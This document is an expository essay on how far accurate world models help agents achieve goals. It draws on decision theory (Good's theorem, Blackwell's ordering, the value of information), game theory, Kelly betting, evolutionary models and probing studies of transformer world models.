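# World-Model Accuracy and the Ability to Achieve Goals

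## What counts as an accurate model and as achieving a goal

A world model is anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will change, including in response to the agent's actions. A sea chart is a partial example, because a navigator can use it to predict which courses end on rocks. Decision theorists, control engineers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have all asked how much such predictions help an agent achieve its goals, and whether an agent can do well without them.

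A false model can cause failure even when someone uses it carefully. For example, a navigator who steers carefully by a bad chart may run aground on a shoal that the chart places half a mile too far east. But a thermostat seems to succeed with no model at all. It holds a room at 20 °C all winter without a forecast, by switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

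The navigator example concerns whether a more accurate model improves results, while the thermostat example concerns whether good results require an accurate model. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. Better charts might save ships every year even though some captains get home just as safely by following a pilot boat, in which case accuracy helps but is not required. Conversely, ships might need a chart accurate to ten metres to get through a certain strait, but a chart accurate to one metre might bring no more of them through. A navigator with an excellent chart might also still lose track of the ship's position on it.

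A failure much like the last one has turned up in a neural network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to predict a taxi's next turn from random walks through Manhattan. Inside it they found an almost complete street map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity at least nine times in ten. Yet in a test with unusually long trips, the network made an impossible turn on 8.5% of rides. Late in a ride, the signal for the current position weakened, signals for other intersections interfered with it, and the network made turns that suited the wrong intersection. When the researchers artificially strengthened the position signal, the share of rides with an impossible turn fell to 2.7%.

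### Agents, policies and regret

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contains a small example that illustrates most of the basic terms. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse is the agent, the thing that selects actions. The squares, the ice on them and a piece of cheese make up its environment. A state is one complete arrangement of that environment, such as "mouse in the middle, cheese on the right", and an action is a choice available to the agent, here a step left or right. Because of the ice, the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

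A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action, such as "always step right". Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, stepping right has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and stepping left has 0.30. Regret is how far a result falls short of the best possible result in the same environment, so stepping left has a regret of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and stepping right has none.

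Most goals take more than one step. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which are the chances that taking an action in one state leads to a given next state. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a thermostat's state is the room's temperature, its actions are turning the heater on or off, and the physics of the room determines how the temperature changes. Often the agent cannot see the whole state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions, together with the task.

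*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a set of states that the agent must bring about, perhaps several in a given order, and grades the agent against the best possible policy. An agent with failure rate δ reaches every goal in some set with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. This measure is relative, like regret, and seems right for the two questions, since a navigator who sinks in a storm that no ship could have survived has zero regret, and the shipwreck is not evidence about the accuracy of the chart.

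Low regret can also be accidental. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They reserve the word "agent" for a system that would switch to another policy if its actions came to have different effects. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by their definition. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built something else. The textbook on human feedback uses the word more broadly and counts a thermostat that learns by trial and error as an agent. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat's apparent success without a model may depend on predictions made beforehand by an engineer who understood heaters.

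### Measuring accuracy in bits

Most predictions are probabilities, so a measure of accuracy has to score probabilities. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If a mouse assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cheese on the right", its loss is 0.152 bits when the cheese is there and 3.322 bits when it is not. Its average loss is 0.469 bits if the cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

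No prediction made without further evidence can do better than that average. It is the entropy of the cheese's position. Entropy measures the average uncertainty of a variable and is given by H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, so the cheese's position is much more predictable than a coin flip.

A mouse that assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the right-hand square has an average log loss of 0.795 bits, which is 0.326 bits more than the entropy. This difference is the KL divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), the average extra log loss from predicting with distribution q when the true distribution is p.

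Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the mouse can smell the cheese, and the smell comes from the correct side eight times in ten. Knowing the smell reduces the average uncertainty about the cheese's location from 0.469 bits to 0.364, so the mutual information between the two is 0.105 bits.

None of these quantities measures success. The mouse that believes 0.6 still steps right, so its regret is zero. A mouse that believes 0.4 has a KL divergence of 0.794 bits, steps left, and loses 0.40 of expected cheese. Its error in bits is about two and a half times the first mouse's, but it loses cheese only because its belief is past the point where the better step changes from right to left.

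### Four things that people call a model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reports heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Much of the disagreement about models and success arises because people switch between four meanings of "model", often without noticing.

The most demanding kind of world model is an explicit simulator, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Richens and colleagues similarly define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error stays below some bound ε. Some error is unavoidable. *World model*, a reference entry on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason), rejects exact structural identity as a definition because an agent typically could not hold a perfect copy of its world. *Embedded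 Agency* (2019) explains that an agent living inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate model of it in full detail.

In a weaker sense, a model needs only internal signals whose relations mirror relations in the outside world. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this kind of model implicit, because the knowledge lies in the geometry of the internal representations and the system doesn't simulate future states. Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The robot's control network contains this model if some simple function, for instance a linear one, can read the position from the network's internal activity. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so their definition falls short of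 a full world model. It still excludes some very successful predictors. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game.

Control theorists have a version of the mirroring idea that includes change over time. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a small system as a model of a larger one if letting the large system take a step and then simplifying the result always gives the same answer as simplifying first and then letting the small system take a step.

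Statistical correlation with the environment is a much weaker requirement. A household's gas bill shares mutual information with the weather, because heaters run longer when it is cold, but it is not a model of the weather. The distinction is easier to miss in neural networks. Counts of which words occur near each other already roughly encode, in linear form, facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Finding those facts encoded in a network that received the counts as input therefore shows little about what the network itself computed. Li and colleagues call a model "learned" only if the same kind of simple function could not have extracted it directly from the input.

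An intervention can show whether a system uses the signal or the signal merely accompanies the behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi network's position signal so that it matched a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network next made the turn that led to the destination from that intersection. When they inserted the signal of a random intersection instead, the network made that turn in only 8%.

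Last, an observer can attribute a model to a system. The standard example is the Watt governor, a set of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. One can describe the governor as making inferences about the engine, but in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) prefer to say that it *is* a model, from an outside observer's perspective, rather than that it *has* one. They consider the claim that a system has a model warranted if it leads to new testable predictions, and they regard the distinction between being and having a model as one of degree.

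A system may need to do very little to be interpreted as having beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues prove that any system that has an internal model in their control-theoretic sense and runs without outside input can also be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner, which revises its beliefs in light of evidence. But in the interpretation they construct, the observations never affect the beliefs.

The strength of a claim about world models depends on what "model" means. The cybernetic slogan that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" is startling if a model is a simulator, but much less so if it is a simplified image. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines approximate transition probabilities for its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this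 result to less idealized settings. The result means that someone could approximate those probabilities from the agent's choices, but it leaves open whether the agent itself ever runs a simulation.

Researchers have had this dispute about the taxi network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, first trained networks of this kind and found that nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. They then rebuilt the street map implied by the outputs, found that it contained impossible streets and flyovers, and concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered Manhattan. By their behavioural standard, a network recovers its world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones. Their verdict on the random-walk network holds by that standard. Beckmann and colleagues found a map in that network's internal signals,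 which undercuts only the further inference that garbled output means a garbled internal map. Their correction does not cover two other networks, which had learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes. In those, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections passed the same position-reading test.

### Accuracy about what

It matters where a model is wrong, as well as how often. The simplest score is an average over all of a model's predictions, but a model can score high on average while containing no information about the world. Vafa and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, names a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns so rarely fill up. Vafa and colleagues also prove that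 a program that identified the legal moves perfectly in every position would have recovered the rules completely, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a program that is nearly perfect.

Accuracy about what usually happens also differs from accuracy about what the agent's own actions would cause. Zhu separates predictors that take the agent's next action as an input from passive ones, such as a network that learns from video alone. A passive predictor averages over the behaviour in its data. For example, a navigator might study the logs of a hundred ships that all kept to the deep channel and predict that ships in this bay do not run aground. The prediction is accurate for ships that stay in the channel, but a navigator who relies on it to take a shortcut outside the channel could run aground.

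A model can also be judged by its accuracy on the questions that the agent needs answered. A harbour chart that gets the depths right does very well on this standard, even if it omits every hill on shore. Zhu gives the extreme case of a system that compresses every possible history into the same constant. It predicts its own next internal state without error but is useless for choosing anything. Zhu requires control sufficiency, which means that an agent that sees only the compressed representation can do as well as one that sees the full history. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, similarly defines the value of world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible.

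However, the standard depends on the goal, and goals change. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a network has picked up a proposed world model by examining how it adapts to new tasks. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the paper found evidence that networks tend to group together states that permit the same next moves. This grouping is good enough for predicting which turns are legal at the next corner, but a driver who has to reach a particular address needs to distinguish between corners that allow the same turns, because a left turn at each leads to a different street.

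## What a single decision gains from better information

A driver benefits from telling two corners apart only if the best turn is different at each. For a single decision, this kind of benefit can be calculated exactly as the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a signal instead of before.

Suppose the chance of rain today is 0.3. Staying dry without an umbrella is worth 1, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying an umbrella is worth 0.75 in any weather. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7, so it is better to carry it and get 0.75.

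Suppose a forecaster is right with probability q in both kinds of weather, where q is at least 0.5. A forecast of rain only strengthens the case for the umbrella. A dry forecast changes the choice only if it raises the probability of dry weather above 0.75. By Bayes' rule, that probability is 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)), which exceeds 0.75 when q exceeds 0.5625. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time therefore provides some information (about 0.006 bits) but no value, because a sensible person would carry the umbrella whatever the forecast.

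Above the threshold, a sensible person leaves the umbrella at home after a dry forecast. They get 1 with probability 0.7q, when the forecast is dry and correct, and 0.75 with probability 0.7 − 0.4q, when the forecast is rain. The expected result is therefore 0.525 + 0.4q, which is 0.845 if the forecaster is right 80% of the time and 0.925 if the forecaster is always right. Even a perfect forecast adds only 0.175 to the expected result without one.

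### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson also anticipated Good in a neglected argument published in 1931, which Torsell (2024) discusses in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

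The proof compares two orders of doing the same sums. For each act and each possible signal, multiply the probability of the signal by the expected utility of the act given that signal. For the umbrella and a forecaster who is right 80% of the time, the products are:

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 0.285 | 0.465 | 0.75 |
| Leave it at home | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

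An agent that chooses now has to pick one row, and the best row gives 0.75. An agent that waits for the forecast can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 0.285 + 0.56 = 0.845. In any such table, waiting gives at least as high a total, because the best entry in each column is at least as large as the best row's entry in that column. The totals are equal only when one act is best after every signal, which is why the forecaster with 55% accuracy adds nothing to the total.

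Skyrms also explains the result with a graph. If p is the probability of rain, the best choice is worth the larger of 0.75 and 1 − p. Plotted against p, this is a line that slopes down and then goes flat. The 80% forecaster changes a belief of 0.3 to either 0.63 or 0.10, and these average out to 0.3 when weighted by how often each occurs. Because the line bends upwards, the average of its heights at the two new beliefs is greater than its height at 0.3. This version of the argument doesn't require the agent to learn any statement with certainty. A glimpse of the sky in bad light would be enough, as long as the agent trusts the belief it will have afterwards.

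The proof relies on several assumptions. The information must be free, and gathering it and thinking about it must take no time or effort. Looking must also not change the world. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and lights it to make sure it is dry. The agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act, with the same preferences as before. If someone expects a villain to put a worm in their brain that will make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe, they have good reason not to look. Finally, other people must not act differently because the agent knows more.

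The theorem also concerns expected utility calculated with the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a person believes a forecaster is right 80% of the time, but the forecaster is really flipping a coin. This person will leave the umbrella at home after dry forecasts and average 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725, less than the 0.75 they would get by ignoring the forecasts. So free information can lower actual results if the agent has a false model of the source.

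### When one signal is better for everyone

The umbrella example has one set of payoffs. David Blackwell proved a theorem about when one signal is at least as good as another whatever the payoffs are. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states that this is true for every utility function and every prior probability exactly when the second signal is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first by altering that signal at random, without looking at the world again.

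For example, someone who receives a forecast that is right 90% of the time could reverse one report in eight at random, and the result would be right 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8). The 80% forecast is therefore a degraded copy of the 90% forecast, and nobody has a reason to prefer it. This is the easy half of the theorem, since someone with the better signal can always degrade it and then decide as someone with the worse signal would.

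The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if no random alteration can turn the first signal into the second, then some decision-maker does better with the second. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers signals with infinitely many outcomes.

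The condition is demanding, and in many pairs of signals neither one meets it relative to the other. For example, one forecaster might catch every rainy day but also forecast rain on 20% of dry days, while another never forecasts rain on a dry day but misses 20% of rainy ones. With the original payoffs, the first forecaster gives an average payoff of 0.89 and the second 0.88. For someone who dislikes umbrellas enough to value carrying one at only 0.4, the first gives 0.736 and the second 0.796. The two people would rank the forecasters differently, so neither forecaster is more accurate in a sense that both people would have to accept.

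### More bits can be worth less

Mutual information can rank any two signals, but when neither is a degraded copy of the other, the one with more bits can be worth less. Rauh and colleagues note that this ranking never contradicts Blackwell's ordering, because a degraded copy never carries more bits than the original.

Suppose there are four equally likely states, and an agent earns 1 for correctly saying whether the state is 1. With no information, it should answer "no", which is right with probability 0.75. Learning whether the state is in the pair "1 or 2" or the pair "3 or 4" provides 1 bit but leaves the probability of success at 0.75, because the agent is certain to be right after "3 or 4" and has an even chance after "1 or 2". Learning only whether the state is 1 provides less information, 0.81 bits, but raises the probability of success to 1. The ranking reverses if the agent instead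 earns 1 for naming the correct pair, since it then always succeeds with the first signal but succeeds with probability 0.75 with the second.

Rauh and colleagues give a stranger example, in which blurring the world before observing it improves the result. There are three states, A, B and C, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. An agent can bet on B or C. Either bet pays 1 if it is right and nothing otherwise, so neither pays in state A. One signal has two equally likely readings. After the first, A has probability 3/4 and B has probability 1/4. After the second, B and C are equally likely. This signal carries 0.66 bits about the state, but an agent that uses it earns 3/8 on average, the same as it would earn by always betting on B.

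Now suppose someone erases the difference between A and B before the measurement by replacing either state with a random draw from the two. The blurred signal carries only 0.31 bits, yet the agent now earns 1/2. Much of the information in the sharper signal identified state A, where there was nothing to win. The blurred signal detects B two-thirds of the time, up from a third with the sharper signal.

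*More accurate models can be worse*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, applies the same point to whole world models. It discusses AI agents that learn a predictive model separately from the part that chooses actions. In its example, a villain replaces a hungry tourist's map of restaurants and sights with a thick book that lists who lives at every address in the city. The book contains far more information about the city but is useless for finding somewhere to eat.

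A larger body of information can be less useful even when averaged over many different goals. In tailcalled's second example, the villain locks the tourist in a room where entering a wrong password is fatal. The tourist trades the address book for a library that describes the room's killing machinery in great detail, then learns that the password was on page 152 of the address book. Almost any goal requires getting out alive, so the larger library is worse for nearly every goal.

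Both examples replace one model with another. If the tourist had kept the map and received the address book as well, Good's theorem would apply, and the book would at worst be useless. One commenter on the post objected that a model can only be accurate relative to a distribution of questions, and that the obvious choice is the questions the agent asks while deciding what to do. By that standard, the address book was never the more accurate model. Tailcalled answered that machine learning researchers do in practice score models on a fixed set of samples, and that when an agent learns by acting, the data it sees also depend on its decisions. I think the commenter has the right concept of accuracy, but tailcalled is right about how models are scored in practice, and a model that scores better on someone else's questions can still be worse on the agent's.

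Another commenter described a case in which added information does harm. Database software uses statistics about the stored data to estimate which plan for running a query is fastest, and more detailed statistics occasionally lead it to choose a slower plan. This probably happens because the software doesn't combine its statistics as an ideal reasoner would, so the case falls outside Good's assumptions.

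### When others respond to what the agent knows

The commenter who asked for a distribution of questions also imagined a powerful being that wants the password to a vault. The being correctly predicts who knows the password and threatens only those people. Knowing the password is then a disadvantage, even though the information is true and took no effort to get.

The same thing can happen between ordinary players of a game. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives an example by Martin Osborne. Ann can play safe or cooperate, and Bob can choose a moderate option or one of two gambles. Which gamble is right depends on a fact that both players think is equally likely to be true or false. If Ann cooperates, Bob gets 2 from the moderate option, 3 from the right gamble and 0 from the wrong one. When neither player knows the fact, a gamble would give Bob only 1.5 on average, so he chooses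 the moderate option, Ann cooperates, and both get 2.

If Bob learns the fact and Ann knows that he has learned it, she can predict that he will take the right gamble. Cooperating would then give her nothing, so she plays safe and gets 1, which limits Bob's payoff to at most 1.5. Bob would do better to refuse the information, even if it were free. If he could learn the fact secretly, Ann would still cooperate and he would get 3. More accurate beliefs hurt Bob here only because Ann knows he has them and changes her choice.

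In a market, information that would benefit one person can lose its value when everyone learns it, because prices adjust. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community of identical people who each own 100 units of corn now and will have 200 units next year if conditions are good (probability 0.6) or 80 if they are bad. They can trade claims to next year's corn but can't produce or store any. One person who secretly learns next year's conditions can trade at the old prices, selling the claims that will turn out worthless and buying the others. This raises that person's expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210. If everyone learns the same news, prices adjust at once, each person ends up with the corn they started with, and expected utility stays at 9.537.

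In Hirshleifer's example, public news becomes valuable again once people can produce. Each person can give up one unit of corn now for 2.5 more units next year, but must choose in advance whether the investment will pay off in good or bad conditions. Public news lets everyone invest for the conditions that will occur. Someone with secret news still invests for the conditions that won't occur, because claims to that harvest, though worthless, sell for more at the old prices.

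Public information can even make everyone worse off, an argument that *Relational Communication* (2019) credits to Hirshleifer. Suppose a coin flip will decide which of two farmers harvests 100 units and which harvests nothing, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what they have. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 50 units and a utility of about 7.07. If a perfect forecast becomes public before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, and each farmer's expected utility, judged before the forecast, is only 5. *Relational Communication* cites Bergemann and Morris for the general explanation that more information can add to the conditions an agreement has to satisfy. Before the forecast, the farmers' deal only had to be attractive on average, but afterward it has to be attractive to the farmer who knows he will get the 100 units.

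Information can also do harm when people use it to coordinate. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), one person wants her action to match both the true state of the world and the action of a neighbour, who wants to match someone else. When a signal becomes public, the neighbour may rely on it to match that third person, and his action may move further from the true state. The first person is worse off if this loss outweighs her gain from knowing more about the state and her neighbour's action.

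### When the choice to look is itself evidence

Even when nobody reacts to the information, the state of the world can be connected to whether the agent looks. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a person choosing between a black box and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which box the person would take without any evidence and put $1 in it. A bystander who saw where the money went offers the person a note that names the box, and the person is 90% confident that the note is right. The person is sure to get the dollar without the note, but if they read it, they will follow it and get 90 cents on average.

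Whichever box the person would choose without reading the note is the one with the money. Good's proof doesn't account for this because it values each box separately. If the person has no idea which box they would choose, each box looks worth 50 cents, and the note looks like a large improvement.

The same kind of difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that the chooser would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first, and supposes that the predictions are just as reliable for people who get this offer. Someone who follows evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for. They would expect to take both boxes after looking, whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the million is missing, so they would refuse to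 look. Skyrms argues that the theorem can be defended in causal decision theory, where an act is judged only by what it brings about. Schwarz disagrees, and his case of the note is a counterexample under causal decision theory too.

### When beliefs are imprecise or preferences change

Good's theorem assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event. Wheeler considers someone who will say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is between 0.1 and 0.9. This person must either take a bet or pay 50 cents to avoid it. The bet pays €1 if Germany wins and a fair coin lands heads, or if Germany loses and the coin lands tails. Otherwise, the person loses €1. Because the coin is fair, the chance of winning the bet is 0.5 whatever Germany's chances are. The bet therefore has an expected value of zero, which is better than losing 50 cents, so the person takes it.

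Suppose Wheeler's decision-maker can see the coin first. If it lands heads, they win only if Germany wins, and if it lands tails, only if Germany loses. Either way, their probability of winning is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. They judge each option by its worst expected value within that range, which for the bet is now −€0.80. They therefore pay the 50 cents whichever way the coin lands, and would prefer not to see it.

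Wheeler concludes that Good's principle has exceptions even for a person acting alone. One could also blame the decision rule. The worst case is that Germany has a 0.1 chance after heads and a 0.9 chance after tails, so no single belief about Germany justifies paying both times. Someone who settled on 0.1 would pay after heads and bet after tails, gaining 15 cents on average.

Preferences that change over time break a different assumption. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse a person who is tempted by something with unknown future harm, can learn about the harm for free, and can't commit to what they will do later. They show that such a person may choose to stop learning, and that every outcome in their model where this happens is better than complete learning.

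For example, suppose smoking gives a pleasure of 1 and a later harm of either 1.5 or 4.5, with equal probability. Beforehand, a person gives the harm its full weight, but when deciding whether to smoke, they give it only half. If they know only the average harm of 3, they count it as 1.5 and abstain. If they learn that the harm is 1.5, they count it as 0.75 and smoke, which leaves them worse off by 0.5 by their earlier judgement. If they learn that it is 4.5, they still abstain. Learning the harm therefore leaves them worse off by 0.25 on average, by that same judgement.

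People may avoid information even when avoiding it isn't good for them. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports a meal experiment in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and the at-risk subjects went on to eat significantly more. The paper's explanation is that people use ignorance as an excuse, which spares them guilt about what they are doing to their future selves. Ignorance helped the present self to indulge in this experiment, whereas in Carrillo and Mariotti's model it restrains the later self.

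### When beliefs have effects of their own

Knowing something can also change the value of an act directly. Schwarz mentions a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would prefer the biography after learning who the villain is, so the reader rationally avoids a free plot summary. A commenter replied that reading the novel for suspense and reading it with the ending known are different acts. Good's proof assumes that the same acts are available before and after learning. Either way, a more accurate belief about the plot makes the reader's evening worse.

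People often make a similar argument for overconfidence, that it raises morale or makes bluffs more credible. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, set those effects aside and still found an advantage. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each individual claims the resource if it believes it is stronger than its rival. It judges its rival's strength with an error that is equally likely to be +ε or −ε, and it may overestimate or underestimate its own strength by a fixed amount. Strategies that gain more become more common in the population.

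The results depend on the ratio of benefit to cost, r/c. When r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population consists of individuals that overestimate themselves by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if the errors are small enough. Below 1/3, a population can settle on underconfidence. When Johnson and Fowler let the errors follow a normal distribution instead, overconfidence evolved when r/c was above about 0.7 and underconfidence evolved below that, so accurate self-assessment was stable only at the threshold itself. The best amount of bias also grew with the uncertainty about rivals. Without uncertainty, the weaker individual always gives way, so overconfidence has no benefit.

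The individuals in this model follow a fixed rule that ignores the stakes, which makes the result weaker evidence against accurate beliefs than it may seem. If a resource is worth ten times what an individual loses by fighting, then fighting brings a net gain on average whenever the chance of winning is above 10%. Yet an unbiased individual in the model gives way whenever it thinks it is even slightly weaker. Overconfidence corrects for this excessive caution. Johnson and Fowler observe that the biased individuals behave as if they were calculating the expected outcome of a risky choice, which would take much more thought. An individual that judged its own strength accurately and did that calculation could make the same claims.

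## When predictive accuracy sets the rate of growth

In a single decision, a more accurate belief has no value if it doesn't change the best act. But in the special case where someone bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings, so that each round multiplies their wealth, every bit of accuracy adds the same amount to the rate at which their wealth grows.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched, and the bookmakers pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler can stake everything and double their money on each bet. Kelly measured growth as the average base-2 logarithm of the factor by which wealth multiplies per bet, so doubling every time is a growth rate of 1 bit.

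Now suppose the wire is right only 60% of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, which multiplies by 1.2 each round, but the gambler goes broke the first time the wire is wrong. The average keeps rising only because of the shrinking chance that the gambler is still winning and has a very large fortune. Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed share of their wealth. If the wire is right with probability q, wealth grows fastest when that share is 2q − 1, here 20%.

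### Growth as information minus error

The general result takes one line of algebra. Suppose the bookmaker pays 1/r(s) dollars for each dollar staked on outcome s, where the numbers r(s) add up to 1. They are the probabilities that the odds imply, and the bookmaker takes no cut. A gambler who puts a share b(s) of their wealth on each outcome multiplies that wealth by b(s)/r(s) when s happens. (They can stake everything without risking everything, because equal stakes on both sides of an even bet cancel out.) If the true probabilities are p(s), the growth rate is

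Σ p log₂(b/r) = Σ p log₂(p/r) − Σ p log₂(p/b).

The first term on the right is the KL divergence between the truth and the odds, which measures how much there is to know beyond what the odds imply. The second is the KL divergence between the truth and the gambler's stakes. It is zero when the stakes equal the true probabilities, so the best gambler bets in proportion to those probabilities and ignores the odds. If a gambler bets in proportion to a mistaken belief, their growth rate falls below the maximum by exactly the KL divergence between the truth and that belief.

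If the odds match the long-run frequencies and the gambler receives a signal, the first term averages to the mutual information between the signal and the outcome. Kelly showed that a signal adds this amount to the best growth rate even when the odds are wrong, and *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) contains a short proof.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and a bookmaker pays even money. Gamblers with different beliefs would do as follows:

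| Belief in heads | Share of wealth staked on heads | Growth per round, in bits | What $100 becomes after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 | $100 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.029 | $749 |
| 0.7 | 40% | −0.004 | $78 |
| 0.8 | 60% | −0.122 | $0.02 |

Knowing the true probability provides 0.029 bits of information beyond the odds. The KL divergence from the truth is slightly larger than this for the belief of 0.7, at 0.033 bits, and much larger for the belief of 0.8, at 0.151 bits.

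The last three gamblers all know which side to bet on, and with a fixed stake they would do equally well. But when they choose their own stakes, the two overconfident ones do worse than the gambler who knows nothing about the coin and doesn't bet. A gambler whose belief is about 0.695 breaks even. Underconfidence is much safer, since a gambler with any belief between 0.5 and 0.6 still makes money.

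An overconfident gambler can't detect the mistake from their own calculations. Someone who believes the probability of winning is 0.8 expects their money to grow by 0.278 bits a round, and expects the money of a gambler who stakes only 20% to grow by 0.146. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves a version of this for investors who trade continuously. A badly chosen portfolio falls short of the best one by a KL divergence under the true probabilities, but seems to beat it by the KL divergence in the opposite direction under the mistaken probabilities that would justify choosing it.

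### What the gambler has to be able to do

Kelly required that the gambler be able to reinvest profits and vary the stakes. He imagined a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. With the 0.6 coin, he gains 20 cents a week on average whether he believes his chance of winning is 0.51 or 0.99.

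A bookmaker's cut also breaks the exact link between predictive accuracy and growth. Suppose a winning $1 bet pays back only $1.60, including the stake. Each dollar bet on the 0.6 coin then returns 96 cents on average, so Kelly's gambler doesn't bet, and knowing the coin's bias is worth nothing. As in the umbrella example, information has no value until it passes a threshold.

The result also depends on how success is measured. In the coin example, the gambler who believes 0.8 averages about $8.4 million after 100 rounds, against about $5,050 for the gambler with the accurate belief. The overconfident gambler loses money about nine times in ten, but the rare winning runs are large enough to produce the higher average. Kelly accepted that in a game with a fixed end, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He claimed that in an endless game, his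 gambler will, with probability one, get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead.

### Plants that bet on the weather

Lineages of organisms have to reinvest, because this year's survivors produce next year's population. Some desert plants live for one season and die without offspring if they germinate before a drought. Their seeds germinate over several years, so each drought kills some of them but the lineage survives.

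*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) applied Kelly's mathematics to such lineages. In its simplest model, each organism develops into one of several forms and survives only if its form suits that year's environment. The fractions of the population that take each form correspond to the gambler's stakes. The lineage's growth rate is the rate it would have with perfect foresight, minus the entropy of the environment, minus the KL divergence between the frequencies of the environments and the fractions that take each form. A cue about the coming year can raise the growth rate by the cue's mutual information with the environment.

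The paper explains this with ten equally likely environments. Without a cue, a tenth of the population survives each year. A cue with 1 bit of information narrows the possibilities to five, so a fifth survives, and the population grows twice as fast.

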